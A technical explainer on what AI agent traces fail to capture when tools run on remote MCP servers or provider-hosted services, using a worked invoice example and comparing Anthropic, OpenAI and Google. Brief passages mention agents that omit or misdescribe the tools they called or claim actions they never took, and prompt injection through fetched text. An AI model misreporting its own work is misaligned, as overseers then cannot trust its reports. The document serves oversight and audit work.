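# What agent traces miss inside MCP servers and provider-hosted tools

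## What a trace shows when a tool runs on someone else's computer

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that acts on its requests. The model cannot send an email or query a database by itself. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, the host application passes the request to that tool, and the tool's result goes back to the model. The host application is the program that runs the agent, and it normally keeps the record of the run.

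Developers call this record a trace and each timed entry in it a span, terms that come from distributed software. *Traces*, part of the documentation for the open standard OpenTelemetry, describes a span as one unit of work with a name, a start, an end, a status and the identifier of its parent span. The parent identifiers link the spans into a tree. An agent's turn contains a tool call, and the tool call could contain every step the tool took, but only if someone records those steps as spans. Usually only the people running the tool can do this.

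OpenAI's *Tracing*, the company's guide to its trace dashboard, shows a recorded session in which an agent worked for 1 minute 37 seconds. The trace contains 3 agent spans, 11 spans for model responses and 10 for tool calls. One of the tool calls, to a tool named `demo_capability_probe`, took 87 milliseconds. Its entry records the server label, tool name, arguments, response and the status "completed", and has no child spans. If the tool had contacted three other companies in those 87 milliseconds and returned the same response, the entry would look the same.

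### Four places a tool can run

The tool in that session used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and call tools offered by separate programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. It is now the de facto standard for connecting AI services, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

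An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, wherever it runs. According to the standard's official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the host application opens a separate connection to each server, requests its list of tools and receives a description of each tool, which includes its name, its input format and a text explaining what it does. The host application passes these descriptions to the model. When the model picks a tool, the host application sends the server a "tools/call" request and returns the reply to the model. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries. The popular host applications they examined display the tool's name, parameters and result for each call, so a user watching the screen learns about as much as the trace holds.

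Where a tool runs determines who could learn more than the trace shows. A local MCP server is a process that the host application starts on the user's own machine. The trace records the call and the reply, as it would for a remote server, but the user could also watch which files the process opens and which addresses it contacts. Users who do not watch cannot see the commands it runs, a risk that Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists for local servers.

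A remote MCP server uses the same protocol over the web but runs on a machine controlled by the tool operator (whoever runs the code behind a tool). Sentry, for instance, runs its official server on its own platform. Monitoring the user's machine can't show what happens inside such a server. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a system that matches an agent's trace against what the operating system recorded, and lists remote execution among the limits of such a system.

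A provider-hosted tool, such as web search or code execution, runs on the model provider's infrastructure during a model request. Anthropic's *Server tools* documentation says, "The API runs the tool internally." The host application sends a prompt but not the tool call, and the call and its result normally arrive together in the model's response.

The last case is a third-party API behind a wrapper. The wrapper may be an MCP server or a few lines of code in the host application, and it translates the tool call into a request to a service that another company sells, such as payments or mail. There can then be two operators between the call and its effect, and the agent's owner may not know that the second one exists.

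What a trace shows of a remote tool depends more on who controls the server than on where it runs. Volkov and Eckel (2025), two developers of agent software, make this distinction in their conference talk *The State of MCP Observability*. A developer who owns a server in another data centre can add spans inside it and see them in the trace, but a call to a server that GitHub or Stripe runs appears as one opaque span.

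### An invoice sent by email

Suppose a design studio asks its agent to send invoice 1047 to a client. The studio has connected the agent to a remote MCP server that an invoicing company runs, and the server offers a tool named "send_invoice". The model picks it. The host application then sends this request, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) prescribes, minus the version and capability fields that go with every request:

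```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice_id": "INV-1047",
      "to": "accounts@client.example"
    }
  }
}
```

Two seconds later the reply arrives:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Invoice INV-1047 sent." }
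    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host application writes a span with the arguments, the reply and a duration of two seconds. The agent tells the studio that the invoice has gone out. Here is one way the server could have spent the two seconds:

1. It took a credential for a mail service from its own store. The credential belonged to the invoicing company and not to the studio.
2. It fetched an invoice template from a web address.
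3. It sent the invoice to a language model, at a provider the studio has never dealt with, to get a polite covering note.
4. It passed the message to the mail service, received a time-out error and tried again.
5. It added a second recipient in blind copy.
6. It stored a copy of the invoice and the client's address.

All of this may be harmless. Invoicing companies keep copies for their customers, and most software retries after a time-out. But a server could return the same line of text if it did none of this, or if it queued the message and never sent it.

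An MCP server can attach structured data to a result and publish a schema for it, so "send_invoice" could return the full list of recipients and the mail service's message number. But the operator writes that schema, just as the operator's code sets the "isError" flag, and the protocol does not require the server to report what it did between the call and the result.

Four kinds of information are missing from the trace. Side effects are changes or data transfers that a tool causes besides returning a value. Here they are the blind copy, the stored invoice and the email that the studio wanted. Fetched content is whatever the tool read while it ran, such as the template. Text from outside can carry a mistake or a planted instruction into the tool's output, and someone who has only the trace cannot read that text. Errors include the time-out that the server handled without reporting, and silent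 failures, in which a call returns a normal-looking result without having done what the caller asked. Inner calls are the tool's own requests to language models or upstream services (other systems it contacts to do its work), along with the credentials it used for them.

One event can belong to several kinds. For example, if the mail service accepted the first message before timing out, the retry in step 4 was an inner call, followed an error, and put a second invoice in the client's inbox.

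MCP has had channels that could carry some of this back. A feature called sampling let a server request language model output through the host application, so the covering note in step 3 would have passed through the studio's own software. Another feature, logging, let a server send log messages to the host application's side of the connection. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 version of the protocol deprecates both. They keep working for at least a year, but new servers should call model providers directly and write their logs elsewhere. Van Gent's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (2026) gives the reasons: few host applications had ever supported sampling, sampling gave attackers an opening for prompt injection and data theft, and mature logging tools already existed outside the protocol. These are decent reasons, and with adoption so low the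 practical loss is probably small, but new servers will make their model calls where the host application cannot record them.

### Who could have recorded it

Somebody was in a position to record each of the six steps. No single party was in a position to record the whole story.

| Party | In the invoice example | Placed to record | Out of its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host application | The studio's agent software | The conversation, the tool description, the arguments, the reply, the timing | What the server did between request and reply |
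| Tool operator | The invoicing company | The request as it arrived, the credential, the template, the retry, the upstream requests, the stored copy | The rest of the conversation, and so the reason for the call |
| Model provider | The company whose model drives the agent | The prompts, the model's tool requests, the results that went back to the model; for a provider-hosted tool, the tool's internals too | What an outside MCP server did |
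| Upstream service | The mail service | Each message it received, the recipients, the account that submitted it, the delivery | Which agent or person wanted the message sent |

The Model Context Protocol deliberately limits what a tool's operator can see. Under the design principles in its *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host application, and a server receives only the context it needs. This is good for privacy, but it means that one company knows why the agent made the call and a different company knows what the call did.

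The mail service may not be able to tell which agent a request came from. Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes wrappers that send the same client identifier to the API behind them, whichever agent made the request. If the invoicing company's software works this way, the mail service's log would list that software as the client for every customer's invoices.

The protocol leaves the design of audit logs, the records of who accessed or changed what, to implementers. The NSA paper finds that, as a result, many implementations keep no logs or only minimal operational data. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists the lack of a built-in audit trail as a separate threat. The specification recommends that host applications log tool use for audit purposes but does not require it.

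### Why the gap matters

The first problem for a developer is finding out why a call is slow. Volkov demonstrated a trace of an agent calling a body-mass-index calculator over MCP, which showed how long the call took but not what had taken the time. Eckel then showed an agent fetching an article through a server, once as an outsider would see it and once as the server's owner would. The outsider saw a single span, while the owner saw about 350 milliseconds of web requests and then a step that converted the page to plain text formatting, so the owner would know which of the two to fix.

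Duplicates are a harder problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sends the same payment instruction twice. The person on call first has to find out whether the tool executed twice or one execution left two visible records. The paper suggests separate fields for the dispatch of a call, its acknowledgment, the returned data and an identifier for the external effect. A host application can fill in the dispatch and the returned data itself, but the operator has to supply the identifier, which for the invoice would be the mail service's message number.

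Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the MCP client has to issue it again under a new identifier. According to the NSA paper, MCP does not itself enforce idempotency, the property that repeating an operation has no further effect. So if the studio's connection drops after the email goes out but before the reply arrives, the second request may send the studio's customer a duplicate invoice, and the trace will show only one failed call and one successful one.

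Suppose the client complains that a stranger has its billing details. The studio's trace shows one recipient, which indicates that the agent did not supply the second address, but it cannot show who did or where the copy went. The investigator needs the invoicing company's logs to find that out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues for keeping activity logs for each component of an agent, so that investigators can assess what each one contributed, but the company may have kept none or may decline to share them. Repeating the call might not help either, because a server's behaviour can change without notice after a user has approved it. The "send_invoice" that an investigator tests may therefore differ from the one that ran.

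People also use traces to check an agent's account of its own work. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a framework for testing the security of MCP servers, relies on logged protocol events because agents can omit, rename or misdescribe the tools they called. These logs can expose an agent that claims to have sent an email it never tried to send. But if a tool falsely replies "Invoice INV-1047 sent" and the agent repeats it, the agent's report will match the trace and still be wrong.

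A manager who learns of the blind copy and knows only that an agent sent the invoice could just as easily make the opposite mistake and blame the agent. Wong and Chen separate what software reported from what a machine observed because, they argue, a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown".

### Four views on who should keep the record

There are four views on what to do about the gap:

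- The call and the result are enough. The host application should record its own side well, and the tool's internals are the operator's business.
- The tool operator should record its own work and share it. Trace context, a set of identifiers that travels with the request, would let the operator's spans join the host application's trace.
- Somebody should watch the tool from outside, for example at the level of the operating system or the network, without relying on the tool to describe itself.
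- The operator should issue a receipt for each call: a signed record that binds the call to its inputs, output and time.

The choice between them depends largely on how often tools do things they do not declare, how often failures look like normal results, and how complete providers' existing records are. If tools almost never do undeclared things, recording only the call and the result loses little, and watching from outside takes a lot of effort for little benefit. If failures often look like normal results, a record of the reply is weak evidence that anything happened, even if the reply is signed. Asking operators to share their logs helps the studio only if those logs include the blind copy.

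## The case for returning only the call and the result, and what hosted tools disclose

A company that runs a tool has good reasons to keep the tool's workings out of its customers' traces. Under a principle programmers call encapsulation, the maker of a component publishes its inputs and outputs and keeps the rest private. Nearly all software depends on this. The design studio, for example, does not know which mail service its invoicing company uses, and usually has no reason to find out.

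### The argument from encapsulation

On this view, a caller depends on a tool's contract rather than its implementation. The contract for "send_invoice" is roughly that the client receives invoice 1047 once, at the address the studio gave, or the studio gets an error. The studio loses nothing by not knowing about the template and the time-out as long as the tool meets this contract. If the tool breaks it, the studio has to contact the invoicing company anyway, because nobody else can repair the tool.

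Disclosure would also make the tool harder to change. Suppose the invoicing company sent its customers a span for every internal step. One customer would build an alert on mail timeouts, another would count template fetches in a monthly report, and the company could no longer switch mail services without breaking their software.

Anthropic has used this freedom with its own search tool. The basic version puts every search result into the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at once. In versions labelled 20260209 and later, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model writes a program that filters the results first, so only the relevant parts reach the context window. Although the tool's internals have changed, a developer who cares only about questions and cited answers can move to the new version by changing one string in the request.

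Another reason to return only the call and the result is that a fuller log can expose secrets. The invoicing company's internal log might hold its mail credentials, or other studios' invoices if the server sends them in batches. A fuller log can also expose the customer's secrets. OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents a setting that lets hosted code contact listed domains, and the developer can attach a secret value for the system to inject for a given domain. A complete log of the code's network requests could copy that secret into a trace that the whole team can open.

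Cost is another reason to return less, because providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. Search results count as input tokens while the model continues searching, and again in later turns of the conversation. Anthropic's stated reason for filtering results before the model reads them is also to use fewer tokens.

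But the token argument only supports returning less to the model. The host application can still record text that the model never reads, and storage is far cheaper than tokens. The remaining reason to leave text out of the trace is that text nobody keeps cannot leak, and nobody has to protect it or delete it on request. A developer could weigh that benefit against the need for evidence if the provider left the choice open.

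### What comes back from a hosted search

Suppose the studio's agent has to look up the Norwegian VAT rate before it prepares an invoice, and uses Anthropic's basic web search. The response contains the query in plain text. For each page found, it contains an entry like this one:

```json
{
  "type": "web_search_result",
  "url": "(address of the page)",
  "title": "VAT on services in Norway",
  "page_age": "April 30, 2026",
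  "encrypted_content": "EqgfCioIARgB..."
}
```

The "page_age" field gives the date when the site was last updated. The "encrypted_content" field holds the text that the model read, which the studio cannot decrypt. The studio still has to keep it, because the next request in the conversation must return the block unchanged. The API then decrypts the text and restores the search results in the model's context. If the block is missing or altered, the request fails. Anthropic documents this use of the field but gives no reason for the encryption.

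The answer comes with citations, which developers cannot turn off. Each citation includes the page's address, its title, and up to 150 characters of the cited text.

If the agent puts the wrong rate on the invoice, the studio can open the page to check it. If the page has changed since, the studio has at most 150 characters of text per citation, and none from pages the model read but didn't cite. The studio could send the old conversation back and ask the model to quote the page, since the API would restore the text, but it would then be relying on the model's reading of the page, which is what it wanted to check.

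The API discloses more about errors. When a search fails, it still returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, and puts an error object inside the response. The error code distinguishes, for example, a rate limit from an overlong query or an exhausted search allowance, while a single code, "unavailable", covers internal errors. A search that works but finds nothing returns an empty list and no error. These details are enough for a caller to decide whether to retry, but monitoring software that counts failed HTTP requests will not count any of these failures.

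The documented search fields do not include a start or end time. A developer who streams the response can still time a search by measuring the pause between the query and the results. Without streaming, the whole response arrives at once, so the developer cannot tell how long any one search took.

### Searches that run from inside code

The newer versions of the tool filter search results with code, which Anthropic calls dynamic filtering. The API automatically sets up a container, an isolated environment for running code. The model writes a program that calls the search tool and processes the results, then reads the program's output.

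By default, each search the program runs still has its own query block and results block in the response, along with a "caller" field that identifies the code execution call that made the search. Anthropic does not specify whether the program's printed output, which may repeat text from the search results, is returned readable or encrypted.

In versions labelled 20260318 and later, the developer can also drop these blocks of nested queries and results from the response by setting "response_inclusion" to "excluded". According to Anthropic, the setting is for agent workflows that do not need the raw search content. It does not save tokens, because the model reads the program's output and not these blocks. Results from direct searches, and from a program that paused before it finished, always come back in full because the developer has to send them back in the next request.

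Setting "excluded" removes the list of pages from the trace. A query may still appear in the program's text if the model wrote it there literally, but if the program builds its queries from earlier results, the trace would contain only the code that builds them. The number of searches should still be known, because Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches and reports a count with each response.

Filtering also changed what Anthropic stores. The basic search tool qualifies for Zero Data Retention, an arrangement for customers who do not want Anthropic to keep their data. The filtering versions do not qualify by default because they rely on code execution. *Code Execution Tool*, a page in the documentation for the agent framework Agno, reports that Anthropic keeps container data, including uploaded files and execution output, for up to 30 days. Filtering saved tokens but led to more stored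 data, and neither the query nor the answer would have shown this.

Anthropic handled this change the way the encapsulation argument requires, so the change is a weaker argument against closed tools than it might have been. Anthropic released the new behaviour under a new version label, documented its effect on retention, and provided a setting that turns filtering off and restores eligibility. A studio that had promised its clients not to leave their data with third parties could have learned all this before upgrading.

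### Fetched pages and executed code

Anthropic's web fetch tool retrieves a page whose address the model already has, and it returns much more than search does. The response contains the full text by default, along with the address, title and retrieval time. PDFs come back as encoded file data. A trace can therefore include readable text for an article the agent fetched, even if the same article would be unreadable as a search result. A developer who wants evidence of what the model read should probably have the agent fetch the pages that matter.

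Even this record omits some details. The tool may return a cached copy unless the developer turns caching off, and none of the documented result fields marks a copy as cached. Some of the error codes listed in the newer Chinese edition of the documentation, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, have several possible causes. The code "url_not_allowed" can mean that the developer's own domain rules blocked the address, that the site's robots.txt file forbids automated access, that the address is private, or that it seems to contain a password. The code "url_not_accessible" means that the fetch ended in an HTTP error but does not specify which one, so the trace does not show whether the page was gone or the site was briefly down.

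A fetch also sends data out, because the website receives the requested address. Anthropic warns that an agent with access to both sensitive data and untrusted text could leak the data this way, and restricts the tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. The trace contains the address, so this side effect is at least visible. The site's publisher may also record the request, under its own policies. The newer version of the fetch tool also has dynamic filtering and the "response_inclusion" setting, so a developer can remove nested fetches from the response, including their page text.

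Hosted code execution comes closest to a complete record. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the response contains each command, the standard output, the error output and a return code, which is zero for success. When the model creates a file with the tool's text editor, the call contains the file's full text. The container has no internet access, so unless the developer lets the code call other tools, a program in it cannot send a blind copy to anyone and a reader of the trace does not need a network log.

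Files are the main exception. Each command gets an empty output directory, and the API returns identifiers only for files at the top level of that directory. Anything the program writes elsewhere stays in the container. The model isn't told which files were captured, so an agent can truthfully report that it saved a spreadsheet while the trace shows no file. Anthropic suggests having the command print the directory's contents so that the output shows which files are there. The developer can also reopen the container within 30 days of its creation and ask for a missing file.

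### OpenAI's optional fields

OpenAI's web search returns an entry for each action the model takes, which can be running a search, opening a page or looking for a phrase within a page. OpenAI's web search guide says the entry for a search "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. The documented fields give the page's address for the other two actions, plus the phrase when the model looks for one.

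By default the developer also receives the address and title of each page the answer cites. The developer gets the full list of addresses consulted only by requesting "web_search_call.action.sources" through the "include" parameter. According to the guide, this full list is often longer than the list of citations. This full list also includes live third-party data feeds, with labels such as "oai-weather" and "oai-finance".

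The parameter has eight values in OpenAI's *Responses*, the reference for this part of the API, and three of them matter for a trace of search or code:

- "web_search_call.action.sources" adds the addresses consulted.
- "web_search_call.results" adds the search results. OpenAI's guide demonstrates it for image searches, where it returns addresses and metadata, and does not describe a field for the text of a web page.
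- "code_interpreter_call.outputs" adds what the model's Python code printed.

OpenAI's code tool returns the code by default, but not its output. In *BUG*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported the tool as broken, then found that adding the "include" value solved the problem. Without it, the user wrote, all the outputs would be "None". A trace recorded that way shows the program and the model's conclusion, but not the output that the model saw. If the program crashed, the error message would also be missing, because it is part of the printed output.

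Unique AG, a company that documents OpenAI's API for its own customers, notes that the optional outputs include printed text, error text and images but not files that the code saved to disk. Those files appear as citations attached to the model's next message, and the developer downloads them separately. One poster in the same forum thread found the citations empty most of the time with the reasoning models of 2025. OpenAI may well have fixed this since, but a record of an agent's files is unreliable if it depends on how the model words its next message.

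Developers can disable outbound network access from OpenAI's containers or allow a list of domains. The documented fields of a code call contain the code, its status, its container and, on request, its outputs, but no list of connections. A trace that includes the request settings shows which domains the code could contact, but the reader has to work out from the code which ones it did contact.

### MCP calls that the provider makes

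OpenAI can also act as the client of a remote MCP server. The studio would include the address of the invoicing company's server and an access token in its request to OpenAI. OpenAI then retrieves the server's list of tools, the model picks "send_invoice", and OpenAI sends the call. The studio's software never contacts the invoicing company, so monitoring the studio's network would show only its exchange with OpenAI. OpenAI also offers a tunnel for reaching a local server this way.

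The response includes an "mcp_call" entry. An example from Hyperskill, an online programming school, contains the server's label, the tool's name, the arguments, a status, the output and an error field. The studio's host application would have recorded the same information if it had made the call itself. An error is either a failure of the MCP protocol, a failure that the tool reported, or an HTTP error, so a developer can tell an unreachable server from a tool that rejected the request.

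None of these fields covers what the server did. Speakeasy's *How to connect OpenAI Responses API to MCP* gives a joking example in which an agent calls a tool to check whether it may release new software. The tool returns that it is safe because "It's a Tuesday and the vibe is excellent!" The error field is empty, so the call looks successful in the trace.

The developer gets some control before the call. OpenAI can pause and return an approval request that shows which tool the model would call, and its guide recommends using approvals when sharing sensitive data. The developer can also require approval for only some tools, for example by using a "read_only" filter, which selects tools that the server itself has marked as not changing anything.

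### Google's search grounding

Google calls its hosted search "grounding" and returns less than the other two. In the current format, Google documents entries for the queries the model ran and for search suggestions as ready-made HTML, plus citations with a URL and a title. It does not document a field for the text of the pages or for pages the model retrieved but didn't cite.

Google's citations also work differently from Anthropic's. They give the start and end of a passage in the model's answer, and Google's sample code prints that passage under the label "Cited text". In Anthropic's citations, the field "cited_text" holds words from the source. Someone comparing traces from both companies could easily mistake Google's "Cited text" for text from a web page, when it is only the sentence that the page is meant to support.

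Google uses a different format, which it calls grounding metadata. In Google's example, the source links lead to a Google address instead of the publisher's, and the only title given is the publisher's domain. A trace that keeps only these links depends on Google to resolve them later. Google Cloud defines the list of links as supporting references retrieved from the source, so the model may also have read pages that are not listed.

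The table compares the three providers. "Default" means the response includes the item automatically, "optional" means the developer has to request it, and "absent" means no documented field contains it. Google also offers hosted code execution, but its column covers only search.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Default | Default, but sometimes missing | Default |
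| Pages returned | Default | Cited pages default, full list optional | Cited pages default, others absent |
| Text the model read | Encrypted for direct searches, default for fetched pages | Absent for web pages | Absent |
| Code | Default | Default | Not applicable |
| Printed output | Default for ordinary code execution | Optional | Not applicable |
| Files | Default from the output directory, otherwise absent | Default, as citations in the next message | Not applicable |
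| Network activity | Code has no network; for search and fetch, absent beyond page addresses | Absent beyond page addresses | Absent beyond page addresses |
| Errors | Default, inside a successful HTTP response | Search: status default, reason absent. Code: error text optional. MCP: default | Absent |

### What the provider withholds and what the developer loses

Providers cause only some of the gaps in this table. No documented setting makes Anthropic's search text readable or adds page text to an OpenAI or Google search. No documented setting shows the HTTP error behind a failed fetch or why an OpenAI search failed, either. Developers who need this information have to get it another way, for instance by fetching the pages with their own software.

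Much of the rest is available on request. OpenAI leaves out sources and code outputs by default, but one line in the request adds them. Anthropic includes nested searches unless somebody removes them. An investigator who finds these items missing from a trace should check the request settings before concluding that the provider hid them.

Developers also discard data they have already received. The introductory examples in OpenAI's and Google's guides print only the final answer, so a program that logs only that output keeps no record of any tool call. Results can also get separated from their calls. If Claude calls a hosted tool and one of the developer's own tools at the same time, Anthropic returns the hosted call without a result and runs it only with the next request. The missing result is the only sign of this in the response. Trace software that treats each response as complete would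 record an unfinished call and later a separate result with no call, unless it matches the two by their identifier.

In *Images show up in the Logs dashboard but not in the response*, another forum thread from 2025, a developer reported that charts from a code run were visible on OpenAI's website but missing from the data the API returned. The developer may not have requested the outputs, or there may have been a fault. Either way, OpenAI's own record had the images, so it is worth checking the provider's dashboard before treating missing evidence as lost.

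### What the case assumes

The argument from encapsulation works only if a tool's contract accurately describes what the tool does, and an outside operator writes the contract for its own tool. OpenAI's "read_only" filter, for example, relies on the server's own label. If a studio waived approval for every read-only tool, a tool that stores invoices but is labeled read-only would run without approval. The encapsulation argument therefore depends on few tools having false descriptions, and whether that is true is an empirical question.

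The argument also depends on failures showing up as errors. Anthropic's search error codes report failures reasonably well when its software detects them. But an "mcp_call" entry can have the status "completed" and no error even though the call failed. If such failures are common, the studio cannot rely on the contract's promise of "the invoice or an error" and will not know when to complain.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the result includes every effect the caller would care about. Anthropic's offline code container nearly meets it, because the code has few ways to affect anything outside the container. Search meets it less well, because a search mainly affects the model's later output, and the text that affects it is encrypted or missing. Even a full list of pages would not show which ones shaped the answer, and the providers' search logs and citations may differ.

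The assumption is weakest for "send_invoice", because the effect the studio wants happens in the client's inbox, not in the reply. A structured result with the recipients and the message number would strengthen the contract, and the company could still keep its credentials, template and choice of mail service private. The studio could then compare the recipients with the one it had asked for, though it would have to trust that the company's list was accurate.

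## The case for having the tool's operator record and share its work

The invoicing company could record each step as it happened and give the studio more than a list of recipients. The company's server fetched the template, called the language model, retried the email and added the blind copy. If the company labelled its records of those steps with the studio's identifiers, the studio could see them underneath the call in its agent's trace, which now shows only that the call took two seconds.

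Volkov and Eckel argue in their talk that the tool's operator should record and share its work. Eckel reasons that an agent with MCP tools is a distributed system like any other, and engineers have known how to follow requests through such systems for decades. For example, a shop's checkout page may call a separate fraud-checking service. If both send their spans to the same place, an engineer can view them as one trace.

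### How two companies' records join

The link between the records is a short text value called "traceparent". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, defines it in W3C's *Trace Context* (2021). Here is a valid example:

```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

It has four parts, separated by hyphens and written in hexadecimal digits:

| Part | In the example | Meaning |
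|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | The version of the format |
| Trace identifier | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | The whole trace, however many systems take part |
| Parent identifier | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | The caller's span for this request |
| Flags | 01 | The caller may have recorded this request |

The studio's MCP client puts the value in "_meta", a field for metadata that sits beside the tool's name and arguments:

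```json
"params": {
  "name": "send_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "invoice_id": "INV-1047",
    "to": "accounts@client.example"
  },
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
  }
}
```

The two companies' records then join as follows:

1. Before sending the request, the studio's host application opens a span for the tool call. Its identifier is 00f067aa0ba902b7.
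2. The invoicing company's server reads "traceparent" and opens a span of its own. The new span keeps the studio's trace identifier, gets a fresh span identifier, and names the studio's span as its parent.
3. The server records each further step as a span beneath that one.
4. When the server contacts the mail service, it sends a new "traceparent" with the same trace identifier. The parent identifier is now that of the server's own email span, so any spans the mail service records will attach there.
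5. Both companies send their spans to a store that the studio can search, and the store uses the identifiers to build the tree.

If everyone cooperates, the studio sees something like this:

```
send_invoice call                 studio
└─ handle send_invoice            invoicing company
   ├─ fetch template              invoicing company
   ├─ request covering note       invoicing company
   ├─ send email (timed out)      invoicing company
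   ├─ send email (accepted)       invoicing company
   │  └─ deliver message          mail service
   └─ store copy                  invoicing company
```

The studio could then see that the time-out took most of the two seconds and that the client may have received two emails. But the tree has no line for the blind copy, because adding a recipient does not take a separate request. The studio would learn of it only if the company wrote the recipients into the email span. Similarly, it would learn which credential the server used only if the company recorded it. Joining the records gives the studio the order and timing of the steps, but the operator still decides how much to write about each one.

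### Why an HTTP header is not enough

W3C designed "traceparent" as an HTTP header, one of the labelled lines that come before the body of a web request. A header can work for a remote server like the invoicing company's, but MCP messages do not always travel over HTTP. A local server usually exchanges messages with the host application through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program, and these have no headers. Developers can also build their own transports. MCP therefore requires all protocol metadata to travel in the message body, and the HTTP transport copies some of it into headers.

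Even where headers exist, they may identify the connection that delivered a message instead of the tool call inside it, because web servers and proxies often trace HTTP traffic themselves. The developer strawgate (2026) found this problem in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP clients and servers. FastMCP could attach its server spans to the surrounding web request even when the message carried an MCP parent, so the traces contained the right events in the wrong hierarchy. The fix was to use the value in the message as the parent and keep the web request as a side link.

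If the value is in the body, proxies and gateways would have to open each message to read it. The July 2026 version of MCP requires clients to copy the method and tool name into headers so that proxies and gateways can route requests without reading the body, but it does not require clients to copy the trace context. Another proposal, SEP-2028, would forward values from "_meta" to HTTP headers. In late November 2026, it was not among the accepted or final proposals in Model Context Protocol's index. It may not have been rejected, because under the protocol's guidelines a proposal becomes dormant after 180 days without a sponsor, and a new sponsor can revive it.

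### What the July 2026 version of MCP settled

SEP-414, the proposal that added trace context to the MCP specification, dates from April 2025 and is now final. It mostly documented what developers were already doing. The C# software development kit (SDK), a library for building MCP programs, and several other tools already put "traceparent" in "_meta". According to the proposal, the danger was that somebody would choose a different name for the field, such as "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent". A server looking for one name would miss the other, and the trace would break there.

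The proposal reserves three names: "traceparent", "tracestate" for details specific to a monitoring product, and "baggage" for labels the caller wants to send along. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), with these fields a trace could start in the host application, pass through the MCP server, continue into whatever the server calls, and appear as a single tree.

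Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires only that the three values follow W3C's formats "when present". Clients don't have to send them, and a server that ignores them, including "traceparent", still complies with the protocol. The proposal appears under minor changes in the list of changes.

### Software that supports it

When Eckel demonstrated the mechanism in 2025, he had to bypass the TypeScript SDK's convenience functions and use a lower-level interface. This has become much easier, at least in Python. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added tracing to the official Python SDK, and the project merged the change on March 31. The tracing works over standard input and output as well as HTTP.

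A server built with the current Python SDK creates a span for every message it handles, with no extra code from its developer. If the client also uses the SDK, its spans are automatically joined to the server's. But Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, the SDK's guide to the feature, explains that nobody collects the spans until the operator installs an exporter, a component that sends them to a store. Until then the spans do nothing, so leaving the feature on adds almost no overhead.

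The automatic span also records little detail. It holds the method, protocol version, request identifier and tool name, and it is marked as an error if the tool's code crashes or the result's error flag is set. In the invoice example, the server handled the time-out and returned a normal result, so the span would show a success. To record the template, the covering note and the two attempts at sending, the company has to add spans for them or use libraries that do.

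Other SDKs leave more to the developer. *Server Context*, part of the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Ruby SDK, guarantees that the three values reach the tool's code unchanged, but tells developers to connect them to a tracing system themselves. *MCP Tracing*, Langfuse's guide to its monitoring product, notes that client and server produce separate traces by default. It recommends keeping them separate when different teams manage the two sides and want a clear boundary. That describes the studio and the invoicing company fairly well.

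### An operator that gives customers its spans

Google Cloud shows that a large operator can share its side of a tool call. Some of its remote MCP servers create spans for customers' calls and send them to Cloud Trace, Google's tracing service, where customers can search them. To get these spans, the customer's client must send trace context in an HTTP header or in "_meta", with the recording flag set to 1.

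Google suggests using these spans to find out whether a delay came from the client, the network or the server, and whether an agent failed because it chose the wrong tool or because the tool broke. The studio cannot answer either question reliably from its own span. Google's server measures its own processing time, so a customer can subtract that from the total to see how much time the network and client added.

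The arrangement still has gaps. Some Google servers don't support it, and the rest create spans only for tool calls, not for other MCP operations such as listing tools. Requests that fail authentication or a policy check may leave no span. Because the spans depend on the client's flag, a customer who turns tracing on after an incident will not find spans for the calls that caused it.

Google's 13 documented attributes identify the server, the tool, the request, the customer's project and any error. None lists the data the tool read, the changes it made or the other services it contacted. Suppose an agent uses Google's server for BigQuery, a database service, and damages a table. The documented fields would show which tool ran and whether it reported an error, but none would hold the table's name. Google's spans are good evidence of delays and reported failures but much weaker evidence of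 side effects.

### The end of MCP's own log messages

MCP's log messages, which the July 2026 version deprecates, arrive on the same stream that later carries the result. The studio's host application could store a message such as "Connection failed" with the call, without a tracing system or an account with the operator.

The new version also sets stricter rules for the deprecated logging feature. A client used to set a logging level with a separate command. Now, according to Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), the client must opt in to log messages in each request, and the server must not send any for a request without that opt-in. Even when the client opts in, the server does not have to send messages. The feature can be removed no earlier than the first version released on or after July 28, 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's register of deprecated features (2026).

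The feature was unlikely to reveal a blind copy, because log messages must not contain credentials, personal identifying information, or internal details that could help an attacker. An operator following those rules might have to leave out the second recipient's address and could reasonably leave out the name of its mail service. But an honest operator could have used log messages to report the time-out and the retry with very little work.

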